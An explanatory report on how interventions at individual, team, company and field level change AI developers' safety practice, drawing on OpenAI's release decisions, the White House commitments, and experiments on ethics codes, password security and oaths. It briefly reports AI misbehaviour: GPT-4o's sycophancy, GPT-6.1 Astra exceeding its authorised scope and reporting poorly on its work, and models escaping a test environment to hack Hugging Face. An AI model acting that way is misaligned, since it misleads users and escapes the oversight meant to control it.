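# Which interventions change how AI developers behave on safety: individuals, teams, institutions and the field

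## The people who build AI and the four levels of intervention

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding agents and, increasingly, automated research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of these frontier developers. Their staff also do most of the work of checking whether a model is dangerous before others can use it. They test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for signs that it oversteps its instructions, and decide how much of this work to publish. These activities are called safety practice, meaning what developers do to find, reduce or disclose the risks of an AI system, as distinct from what they say about it.

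Many people inside and outside AI companies want better safety practices. They have run training courses for engineers, organised staff letters, set up review committees, drafted company policies, rewritten conference rules and lobbied for statutes. Each of these is an intervention, a deliberate attempt to change a safety practice, and each acts directly on one of four levels: a person, a team, an institution (a company or laboratory) or the field as a whole. Few people have the time or money to work on all four, so it matters which ones affect the important decisions, and that depends on how those decisions are made.

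### From the first doubt to the release decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had voiced concerns about security. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but fell short on "scope and authorization", meaning whether it keeps to what the user has asked for and permitted, and on how it reports on its work. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Jain on the trade-off developers face, since they want a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle but also stays within its task.

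OpenAI has published enough about its procedure for an outsider to trace how a doubt passes from junior staff to the company's leaders. Other developers' procedures differ in the details.

Checking an AI model may start with a single engineer or tester. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that ChatGPT updates went through at the time. Staff ran the candidate model on fixed sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers talked to it at length to catch what the automated tests missed, in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, a red team also attacked or misused the system to find its faults before others did. Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number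 of users and looked at how they rated it.

Decisions about the gravest risks then move up the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI says the group can advise approving the release, running more tests or strengthening protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees its decisions. The Decoder reports that the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with security concerns.

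The people who know most about a fault in a model can rarely stop its launch. This is how OpenAI came to release an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Some expert testers had said beforehand that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the test scores looked good and trial users liked it. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to undo it. OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong call and promised that such doubts could block future launches even when the metrics looked good.

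Seventeen months later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over that kind of behavioral fault. The promise may have contributed, but a serious hacking incident, a pause in training and considerable political attention also came during those months, and any of these may have influenced the decision more.

Outside pressure also affects this decision. When OpenAI cancelled the release, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, as *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes. In April 2025, OpenAI said its policy was to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Conferences and journals influence developers more slowly, by deciding what researchers must disclose to publish. Governments can intervene more directly. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026)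 reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer, on security grounds.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Many large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which safeguards a model needs when it reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies that had one, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company means to release it.

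GPT-6 Astra, the first Astra model, shows how a threshold works in practice. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI still released Astra in September, with stronger protections, as the first model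 it had classified as Critical (*Safety overview*, opening lines).

Crossing a threshold therefore makes a release harder but does not forbid it. The thresholds played no visible part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, because the reasons Jain gave concerned the model's conduct rather than its abilities. OpenAI had already conceded in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

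Outsiders learn about a release mostly from the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers can revise a card after launch. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Because cards are published at launch, a cancelled model normally has none, and Jackson complains that the public must take OpenAI's word that it will fix the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra safely.

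### What each level acts on

Interventions on individuals are meant to change what a person knows, values or is willing to do. One example is a workshop that teaches engineers to recognise deceptive behaviour in a model. Its organisers hope that an engineer who sees something odd will understand what it is and say so.

Interventions on teams change how a group works together, regardless of who is in it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, so that catching the fault would no longer depend on one tester's instinct. Interventions on institutions change a company's policy, structure or distribution of power. Examples include a safety framework and a board committee with the right to delay a launch. Interventions on the field aim to influence everyone in it at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* describes the Forum, which AI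 companies founded jointly, as a place for them to discuss and act on safety together. A conference that refuses papers without a statement of possible harms also acts at this level.

An intervention can act on one level and change behaviour at another. A staff letter works on individuals first, because somebody has to persuade colleagues one at a time to sign. If it succeeds, the company changes what it does. The number of signatures shows only that individuals were persuaded. Evidence that the company changed has to come from its release dates, budgets or policies, and examining those properly is a separate problem.

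In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. If his account is right, a request to individual recruits leads to change at competing companies.

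The opposite also occurs. A company adopts a policy at the top and nothing happens in the teams below.

Law is outside the four levels but can act on any of them. A statute can protect an employee who reports a danger, require a particular test from the team that evaluates a model, oblige a company to publish its safety framework, or hold every developer to one standard. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI was visibly responding to law, but it is harder to say whether law changed any of its practices, since the company also stated that its existing framework remained the foundation and in places went further than the law required.

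### When the policy and the work come apart

Sociologists of organisations use the term "decoupling" for adopting a formal policy while daily work goes on as before. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) applied the concept to technology companies, using 25 interviews with people who work on AI ethics and observations in industry workshops and training programmes. Colleagues mostly approved of the ethics workers' aims, but the ethics workers still met friction from several sources when they tried to put those aims into practice.

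Some companies may adopt such policies for show. But *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which studies product managers, points out that decoupling can also come from below, when people face great uncertainty, have incentives that conflict with the policy, and work in roles that nobody has properly defined or funded. The GPT-4o update fits this description fairly well. OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers had discussed the risk and were working on related problems. But no test in the release process checked for sycophancy, so the rule wasn't enforced at launch.

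The most common mistake in judging an intervention is to treat a new framework, committee or checklist as evidence that developers behave differently. Outsiders can easily see that it exists, but not whether a launch would have gone ahead in the same way without it.

### Two expectations about what drives safety practice

People who try to change developers tend to start from one of two expectations. The first is that safety depends on the judgement and values of those who build AI. Amodei writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. For example, whether a criminal can misuse a model depends on which safeguards its developers chose and how they tested them. Developers also affect the risk of losing control of a model through how carefully they train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.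 From this Amodei derives what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its methods and attracts talent by its conduct, which pushes its competitors to follow.

Amodei has an obvious stake in this view, since it is his stated reason for founding Anthropic, and his evidence about recruits is his own testimony. He can also point to his company's decision in November 2026 to delay the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said the delay could grow if progress on safety and security fell short (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

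The second expectation is that incentives and competition override good intentions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, base it on decades of research on disasters and assume that the people involved usually act in good faith. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Business pressure also led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, which reward releases and growth and give safety reviewers no veto. They argue that allowing people to raise concerns does little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive.

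Some employees of frontier developers seem to share this worry. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports their fear that executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Jackson adds that one company's restraint may not be enough, because competitors can use the delay to get ahead.

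The evidence from disasters is limited, though, because it comes largely from cases in which the warning failed. When a worried engineer manages to stop a launch, there is no accident to investigate, so nobody knows how often such warnings succeed.

The two views overlap. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and his remedy relies on market pressure as much as on conscience. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a good safety culture can let a junior pilot overrule a senior one. They disagree about decisions that give up time, money or competitive position for safety. If values matter most, companies under the same competitive pressure should behave differently depending on who runs them. If incentives matter most, those differences should shrink as safety requires larger sacrifices.

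Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their opposite choices in the same market would be stronger evidence for the first expectation if OpenAI's models had not just broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. That embarrassment gave OpenAI a reason to pause whatever its leaders valued.

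## How to tell whether an intervention changed behaviour

Most changes in safety practice are as hard to explain as OpenAI's pause in August 2026. A company might sign a pledge or set up a committee and then improve its practices over the next year, while competitors, customers and governments are also putting pressure on it. The attribution problem is working out how much of the improvement the intervention caused. That depends on what the company would have done without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it, and some kinds of evidence are much better for this than others.

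The 2023 White House commitments are a good example because researchers have since checked them company by company. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies promised to have red teams attack their models, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The promises were voluntary, and Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that they left open who would audit the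 companies or hold them to account.

### The procedure

An evaluator should first define the practice precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "Publishes safety reports" is too vague. The companies promised reports for significant new releases, but the White House document sets no deadline, and its July version covers only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. People could therefore disagree about whether a company that published its report three weeks after launch had kept its promise. "Publishes the results of its dangerous-capability tests no later than the day of release" is better, because anyone can check it by comparing the publication and release dates.

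The next step is to establish a baseline, meaning what the company was doing before the intervention. According to a commentary from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, all the signers of the July 2023 pledge surely already tested their products before release, and the new element was testing by outsiders. An evaluator who attributed every later red-team exercise to the pledge would therefore credit it with a good deal of testing that companies were already doing.

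A baseline needs to be paired with a comparison group of similar developers whom the intervention did not reach, because practices across the industry may have been improving anyway. In an invented example, companies that signed a safety pledge went from 55% to 69% on some measure of safety practice, while similar companies that never signed went from 40% to 50%. The signers gained 14 points and the others 10, so the estimated effect of the pledge is about 4 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge, an assumption that needs its own justification.

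Then the evaluator should look for a case in which safety and profit conflicted. Most safety work requires little sacrifice from a developer on most days, so a year without such a conflict reveals little about its priorities. Google faced one in March 2025, when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics said it had promised. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report came out three weeks after the launch, according to Fortune, and Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". If Google's account is right, it kept testing under competitive pressure but did not publish the report on time. At that point, outsiders had only Google's word that the testing had happened. In August, Fortune's *British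 lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quoted Google as also saying that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers.

Finally, an evaluator needs to check whether the change lasted. Google had signed the commitments twenty months before the Gemini launch, under an administration that wanted binding rules to follow. By the time of the launch, the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI, too, published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks late that year. The commitments had not expired, since the companies had said they would keep them until regulation covered the same issues. An evaluator who stopped looking at the end of 2024 would have missed all of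 this, so it is worth checking again after the people who pushed for an intervention have left their positions.

### Ranking the evidence

Evidence about safety practice is stronger when it would be harder for a company to produce without changing its behaviour. The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | A chief executive promises to test models before release | The promise costs nothing to make |
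| Published documents | A safety framework or a system card | Staff describe work they already did, or nobody uses the document |
| Working procedures | A test that every model must pass before launch, with staff to run it | Managers shorten or overrule it when a launch date approaches |
| Costly decisions | A company holds back a finished model | The company had some other reason to wait |

GPT-4o's sycophantic update shows why procedures are better evidence of behaviour than documents are. Someone who read only OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy would have expected the update not to be sycophantic.

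The ranking is about whether behaviour changed, not why. A costly decision can be excellent evidence that a company is acting differently but poor evidence for any particular cause. For example, several pressures could explain the training pauses of 2026. Costly decisions are also rare, while documents are plentiful and easy to count, so most systematic studies of AI companies count documents.

### Scoring sixteen companies on their promises

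The fullest check of the White House commitments is of this kind. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then searched what the 16 signers had published up to 31 December 2024, partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

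A company earned a point only if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator. For internal red-teaming, it had to show that its exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Salesforce had disclosed 19 internal exercises but got a zero because it had not shown that they covered those areas.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half, so the agreement is respectable, but the scoring still depends a lot on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what would count as "advancing privacy".

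The average score was 52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract and 53% in the paper's final results. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. Shortly after the first companies signed, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley told Tech Brew (2023) that recent cuts to such teams were a reason for scepticism.

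Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the final table gives 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which got full marks by default in the final table because it does not develop frontier models. Eight companies that make no audio or image models also received all four points for labelling such content by default. Palantir was one of them, so half of its 14 points were default points.

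A zero on weight security means that the researchers found no published evidence of specific protections. The company may still have them, since companies have good reason to keep their defences secret. The signers had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports.

### Why the early signers scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Early commitment may have led to better practice, but at least three other explanations also fit.

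One explanation is a selection effect, in which those who accepted an intervention already differed from those who did not. Engineers who volunteer for a safety course probably cared about safety beforehand, and companies that sign a pledge early may be those that find it easiest to keep. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that the first group of signers already had business practices closer to what the commitments required. The signers may also have influenced the requirements. Nonnecke said that companies wanted to help write the test they would be graded on. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards* that the list covered problems "comfortable to business as usual".

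Inflection's result also supports the selection explanation. It signed in July with the others but scored 37%, below the average of the later group. The other six early signers averaged 74% and were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for safety. High scores are therefore more closely associated with being a large developer in the Forum than with signing early, although one exception is weak evidence. Forum membership itself earned points on two indicators about sharing information, which accounts for about four points of the 24-point gap between the groups.

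The early signers also had more time, but the difference was less than eight weeks. The White House announced the later group on 12 September, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and both groups had over 15 months before the scoring date. The extra weeks could hardly explain a gap of 24 points. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple's score, because Apple had only five months.

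The remaining explanation is that the early signers publish more about what they do. Wang and colleagues list eight companies that had publicly discussed how they were meeting the commitments. The list includes all seven early signers but only Salesforce from the September group. Since the scores depend entirely on published material, a company that has a large policy staff and regularly writes long technical reports will score higher than an equally careful company that publishes little. The default points for labelling favour the later group instead, because six of the eight companies that received them belong to it.

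The July and September signers made slightly different commitments. The July text applied only to models beyond the industry's frontier, but the White House widened it for the September signers to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Better data could separate these explanations. To test for selection, an evaluator could score all the companies on the same indicators as of June 2023, before any had signed. If the early signers were already 20 points ahead, signing did not create the gap. Web archives probably hold enough old company pages to attempt this now. To test for time, the evaluator could score each company the same length of time after it signed, so that Apple also had 15 months. Disclosure is harder to test for, because only an auditor with confidential access or interviews with staff could reveal whether a company follows a practice it has published nothing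 about. If Salesforce's 19 exercises turned out to cover everything on the list, the gap would narrow even though no company had changed its behaviour.

### Why compliance does not show that the pledge worked

A perfect score would show that a company was doing what it had promised, but not that the pledge was the reason. All 16 companies signed, so the study has no non-signers to compare them with, and it has no scores from before the pledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend that signers report after six months on what they did for each commitment, so that the public can tell whether they changed their behaviour.

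Some of the work that earned companies points was clearly done before they signed. Salesforce got its point for protecting children based on a source from 2019, and Meta got two points for a climate partnership and a teaching programme documented in 2022. The researchers' search tool looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Counting earlier work is reasonable in a study of compliance, because a company can keep a promise by continuing what it already does, but it means the total can't be read as the effect of signing.

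Companies also faced other government pressure between the first signatures and the scoring date. The Biden administration issued an executive order on AI, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Six of Microsoft's 22 points, including both of its points on weight security, are based on a document it prepared for the British summit, and it might have written the same document without any request from the White House. Such outside pressure also makes it hard to find companies for comparison. Samsung and Naver, two large South Korean companies, did not sign in 2023, but they operate under a different government and made similar promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

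Decoupling is also hard to detect with yes-or-no indicators. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting some flaws, but not for reporting ways to get a model to help with misuse. The article also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. An indicator that records only whether a company has a red team gives the same score for one week of rushed testing as for three months of careful testing.

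Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. They gave Meta its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The two reviews also disagree about OpenAI's reward programme for finding flaws. Transformer reported that the programme excluded problems with the models themselves, while Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with extending it to cover them. To settle a dispute like this, an evaluator would need to see which reports OpenAI accepted and paid for, and what it fixed as a result.

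The researchers defend their reliance on published material partly on grounds of fairness, since companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. But this also lets a company raise its score without making anything safer. Any public rating based on disclosure has this weakness, including parts of the AI Safety Index.

Low scores can be more informative than high ones, at least where a company has no reason to hide what it does. Secrecy might explain the zeros on weight security, but not why none of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, since such work is meant to reach the public. The criteria were demanding. OpenAI launched a $2 million education fund with Microsoft but did not earn the point, because the fund's description covered only what AI can do, not its limits and effects. Even so, seventeen months after the first companies signed, the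 pledge had not produced any programme that met the researchers' interpretation of that promise.

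## Training, codes of ethics and personal pledges

The cheapest way to influence developers is to tell them what good conduct looks like and ask them to commit to it. Professional societies publish codes of ethics, employers run courses, and campaigners collect signatures on pledges. These interventions act on individuals, so they are much easier to evaluate than the White House commitments. A researcher can give a code or an oath to a random half of a group and compare how the two halves behave.

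### The ACM code of ethics

In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

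The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 29 of the students and 49 of the professionals that the company based its culture on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions developers had posted on an online forum. For each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

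The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. One vignette asked whether they would copy company software to a personal drive to work on it at home. Among professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code of ethics chose to stay late at the office instead, as did 84% of those who had not. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests and polluted less during them. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who had not were willing to write test-evading software.

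Skipping the reading does not seem to explain the result, at least among the students. The researchers tracked whether each student opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page. Excluding the two students who did neither did not change the result.

A modest effect is still possible. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than roughly 25 percentage points on a single vignette. The comparison group had also read that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Reading a code for a few minutes is also a weak intervention. A company that trained its staff on a code for years and disciplined people who broke it might get a different result. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies,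 mostly of managers and business students, that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and others that found no effect.

The choices were also hypothetical. Respondents risked nothing by refusing to write cheating software, so a code of ethics that didn't change their answers seems unlikely to change what developers do when a manager is waiting for the software.

McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they can connect a choice to a notorious case. After the vignettes, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. But students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics, which could explain the difference.

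### Asking developers for security

Researchers at the University of Bonn and their colleagues have tested a more direct approach, asking for the safe behaviour as part of the job. They studied password storage. A careful developer stores only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, so that a thief who copies the database cannot simply read the passwords.

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) had 40 computer science students build the registration process for a social network. They told half of them to store the passwords securely and led the other half to believe the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use. Fourteen of the 20 students told to store passwords securely attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the other 20. Many of those who failed to store the passwords securely said they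 would have done so for a real employer.

To test that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, hired 43 freelancers while posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. Their main comparison excludes one freelancer who suspected a study. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were in a study. The table shows how many participants stored passwords with at least some security. For the 2019 study, it counts only first submissions.

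| Participants | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

Believing the job was real did not make the freelancers careful. Paying them €200 instead of €100 had no significant effect either, but with about ten people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Several freelancers said a client who wanted security should ask for it in the task description. When the researchers asked those whose code stored readable passwords to fix the problem, one wanted another €20. The median freelancer took about three hours to make the change.

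Asking developers to protect the passwords worked better at getting them to try than at getting them to do it well. Of the 13 freelancers who succeeded after being asked, only five scored six points out of seven, the level the researchers treat as industry standard. Five others used an outdated method in its weakest form and scored one point. Training might help these five, since they were willing to protect the passwords but did not know how.

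The freelancers' descriptions of their own habits were a poor guide to what they did. Of the 30 who said they stored passwords securely even without instructions, 14 had first submitted an insecure solution. An evaluator who relied on a survey after a training course could likewise mistake what participants say for what they do.

### The same task with AI assistants

Developers now write much of their code with AI, so these results might be out of date. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the password task with 80 freelancers in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (2026). They split the freelancers into four groups of 20. One group received no special instructions. The other three were told to use an AI tool, to store the passwords securely, or to do both.

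Freelancers' first submissions were more secure on average when they were asked for security, but not when they were told to use AI. On the seven-point security scale, the submissions averaged 1.3 points with neither instruction, 0.3 with the AI instruction alone, 4.0 with the security instruction alone and 3.3 with both. Of the 40 freelancers who had not been asked for security, 32 submitted work that left passwords readable, compared with nine of the 40 who had been asked.

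Within the group that received both instructions, participants who used an AI assistant scored much higher than those who did not. But participants chose whether to follow the AI instruction, so the users and non-users may have differed in other ways.

A smaller laboratory study by the same researchers shows how a developer can ignore good advice. One student asked ChatGPT how to check passwords, and the answer included a secure method among several suggestions for making the program work. The student copied all the suggestions except the secure method.

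These experiments took place in 2023 and 2024, with much weaker assistants than today's. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 professional engineers recruited between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers interviewed each engineer about security, then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks did not mention security. According to the main results, none of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt, although another passage puts the number at 12. Only two noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that any user could edit anyone else's profile, and the other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained.

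Fourteen sessions are too few to estimate how common this is. Still, several of these engineers had described the relevant dangers minutes earlier, so ignorance was not the main problem. Years of experience did not predict who would notice a flaw. Newer assistants may add protections without being asked, which would make the code's safety depend less on the developer and more on the company that trained the assistant.

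### Why a requirement works where a principle does not

The ACM code also has a principle that developers should build secure systems. But to follow it, a developer has to notice that a task raises a security question, work out what the principle requires in that case, and find time for work that nobody has requested. An explicit instruction to "store the passwords securely" points out the security question, makes the extra work part of the job, and gives the client something to check.

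The password experiments and the ACM experiment are not directly comparable, however. The client who asked for secure passwords did want them, and providing them took the freelancer only a few hours. Many of the ACM vignettes involved a real conflict, such as an employer who would benefit from cheating. Asking for safety seems to work well against neglect, but the password experiments do not show what happens when the person giving the instructions would rather not hear about a problem, as may be the case for a manager at a frontier developer with a launch date to meet.

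Requirements cover only the dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Adding more has a drawback, too. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) warns that constant prompting can lead to "security fatigue". Teams can put the most important requests in a checklist, but they still need people who notice what it leaves out.

### What training changes

Medicine and other sciences have for decades taught courses to prevent misconduct, such as inventing data or plagiarism. *Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication* (Marusic, Wager and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the evidence on behalf of Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health care research. According to Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), the review included 31 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, with more than 9,500 participants in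 total.

The review covered researchers' knowledge, beliefs and behaviour, and the evidence on behaviour was especially limited. Marusic and colleagues concluded that the effect of training in responsible research on misconduct was uncertain, because the evidence was of very low quality. The studies also differed too much to combine into one estimate. Training about plagiarism was a partial exception, since it may reduce copying, especially when it includes practical exercises and software that compares a student's text with existing sources. Like the password request, it targets one specific act that somebody can check, although this evidence is also weak.

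A year later, a more favourable review by Watts, Medeiros and colleagues (2017) combined 66 studies of ethics courses in the sciences and found that the courses generally helped and had become more effective over time. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because most studies of ethics courses measure how well people reason about a case or recognise a problem, usually on a test soon after the course. People can improve at both without behaving differently at work, as shown by the engineers who discussed security and then left it out of their prompts.

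Courses in responsible AI have the same problem. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Madaio and colleagues, who found that existing learning materials consist mostly of technical instruction and checklists, while practitioners want to understand how AI systems interact with society. Better materials might satisfy practitioners, but that would not show that they work more safely.

None of the experiments on codes, passwords or AI assistants followed the staff of a frontier developer through a model release. A company could run such a trial fairly cheaply by offering a course to randomly chosen teams this quarter and to the rest next quarter, then counting the faults each team reported and the tests each team added before launch. Anonymous quizzes would be easier to collect but would measure only knowledge.

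### Oaths and signatures

A pledge is meant to affect motivation rather than knowledge. Someone who has promised to be honest may find it harder to lie. The largest test is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game about tax. Players earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their own income and paid tax on the amount they reported, so they could gain by lying. Some first took one of 21 oaths, and others took none.

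Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the share of income that people reported, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best one nearly halved tax evasion. According to IESE Insight, a business school's research magazine, that oath referred specifically to honestly reporting income from the sorting task, and the average gain from an oath was 3.9 percentage points. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best, which is a good reason to test a pledge before asking a profession to sign it.

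Other experiments suggest that oaths change only some kinds of conduct. Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, found that an oath reduced the share of online workers who told big lies by about 27% but did not reduce shirking. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath cut selfish lies among business students by 70% but had no significant effect on lies that made money for both the liar and the other player. This is worrying for AI companies, where colleagues often share the gains from an early launch and the people at risk have no part in the decision.

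It is also unclear how well oaths work outside experiments. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes the tax game as a good guide to real tax compliance. But *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* notes that earlier studies, especially field studies, found no evidence that oaths worked. Its own experiments found a small benefit overall, although the oath increased dishonesty in one of them.

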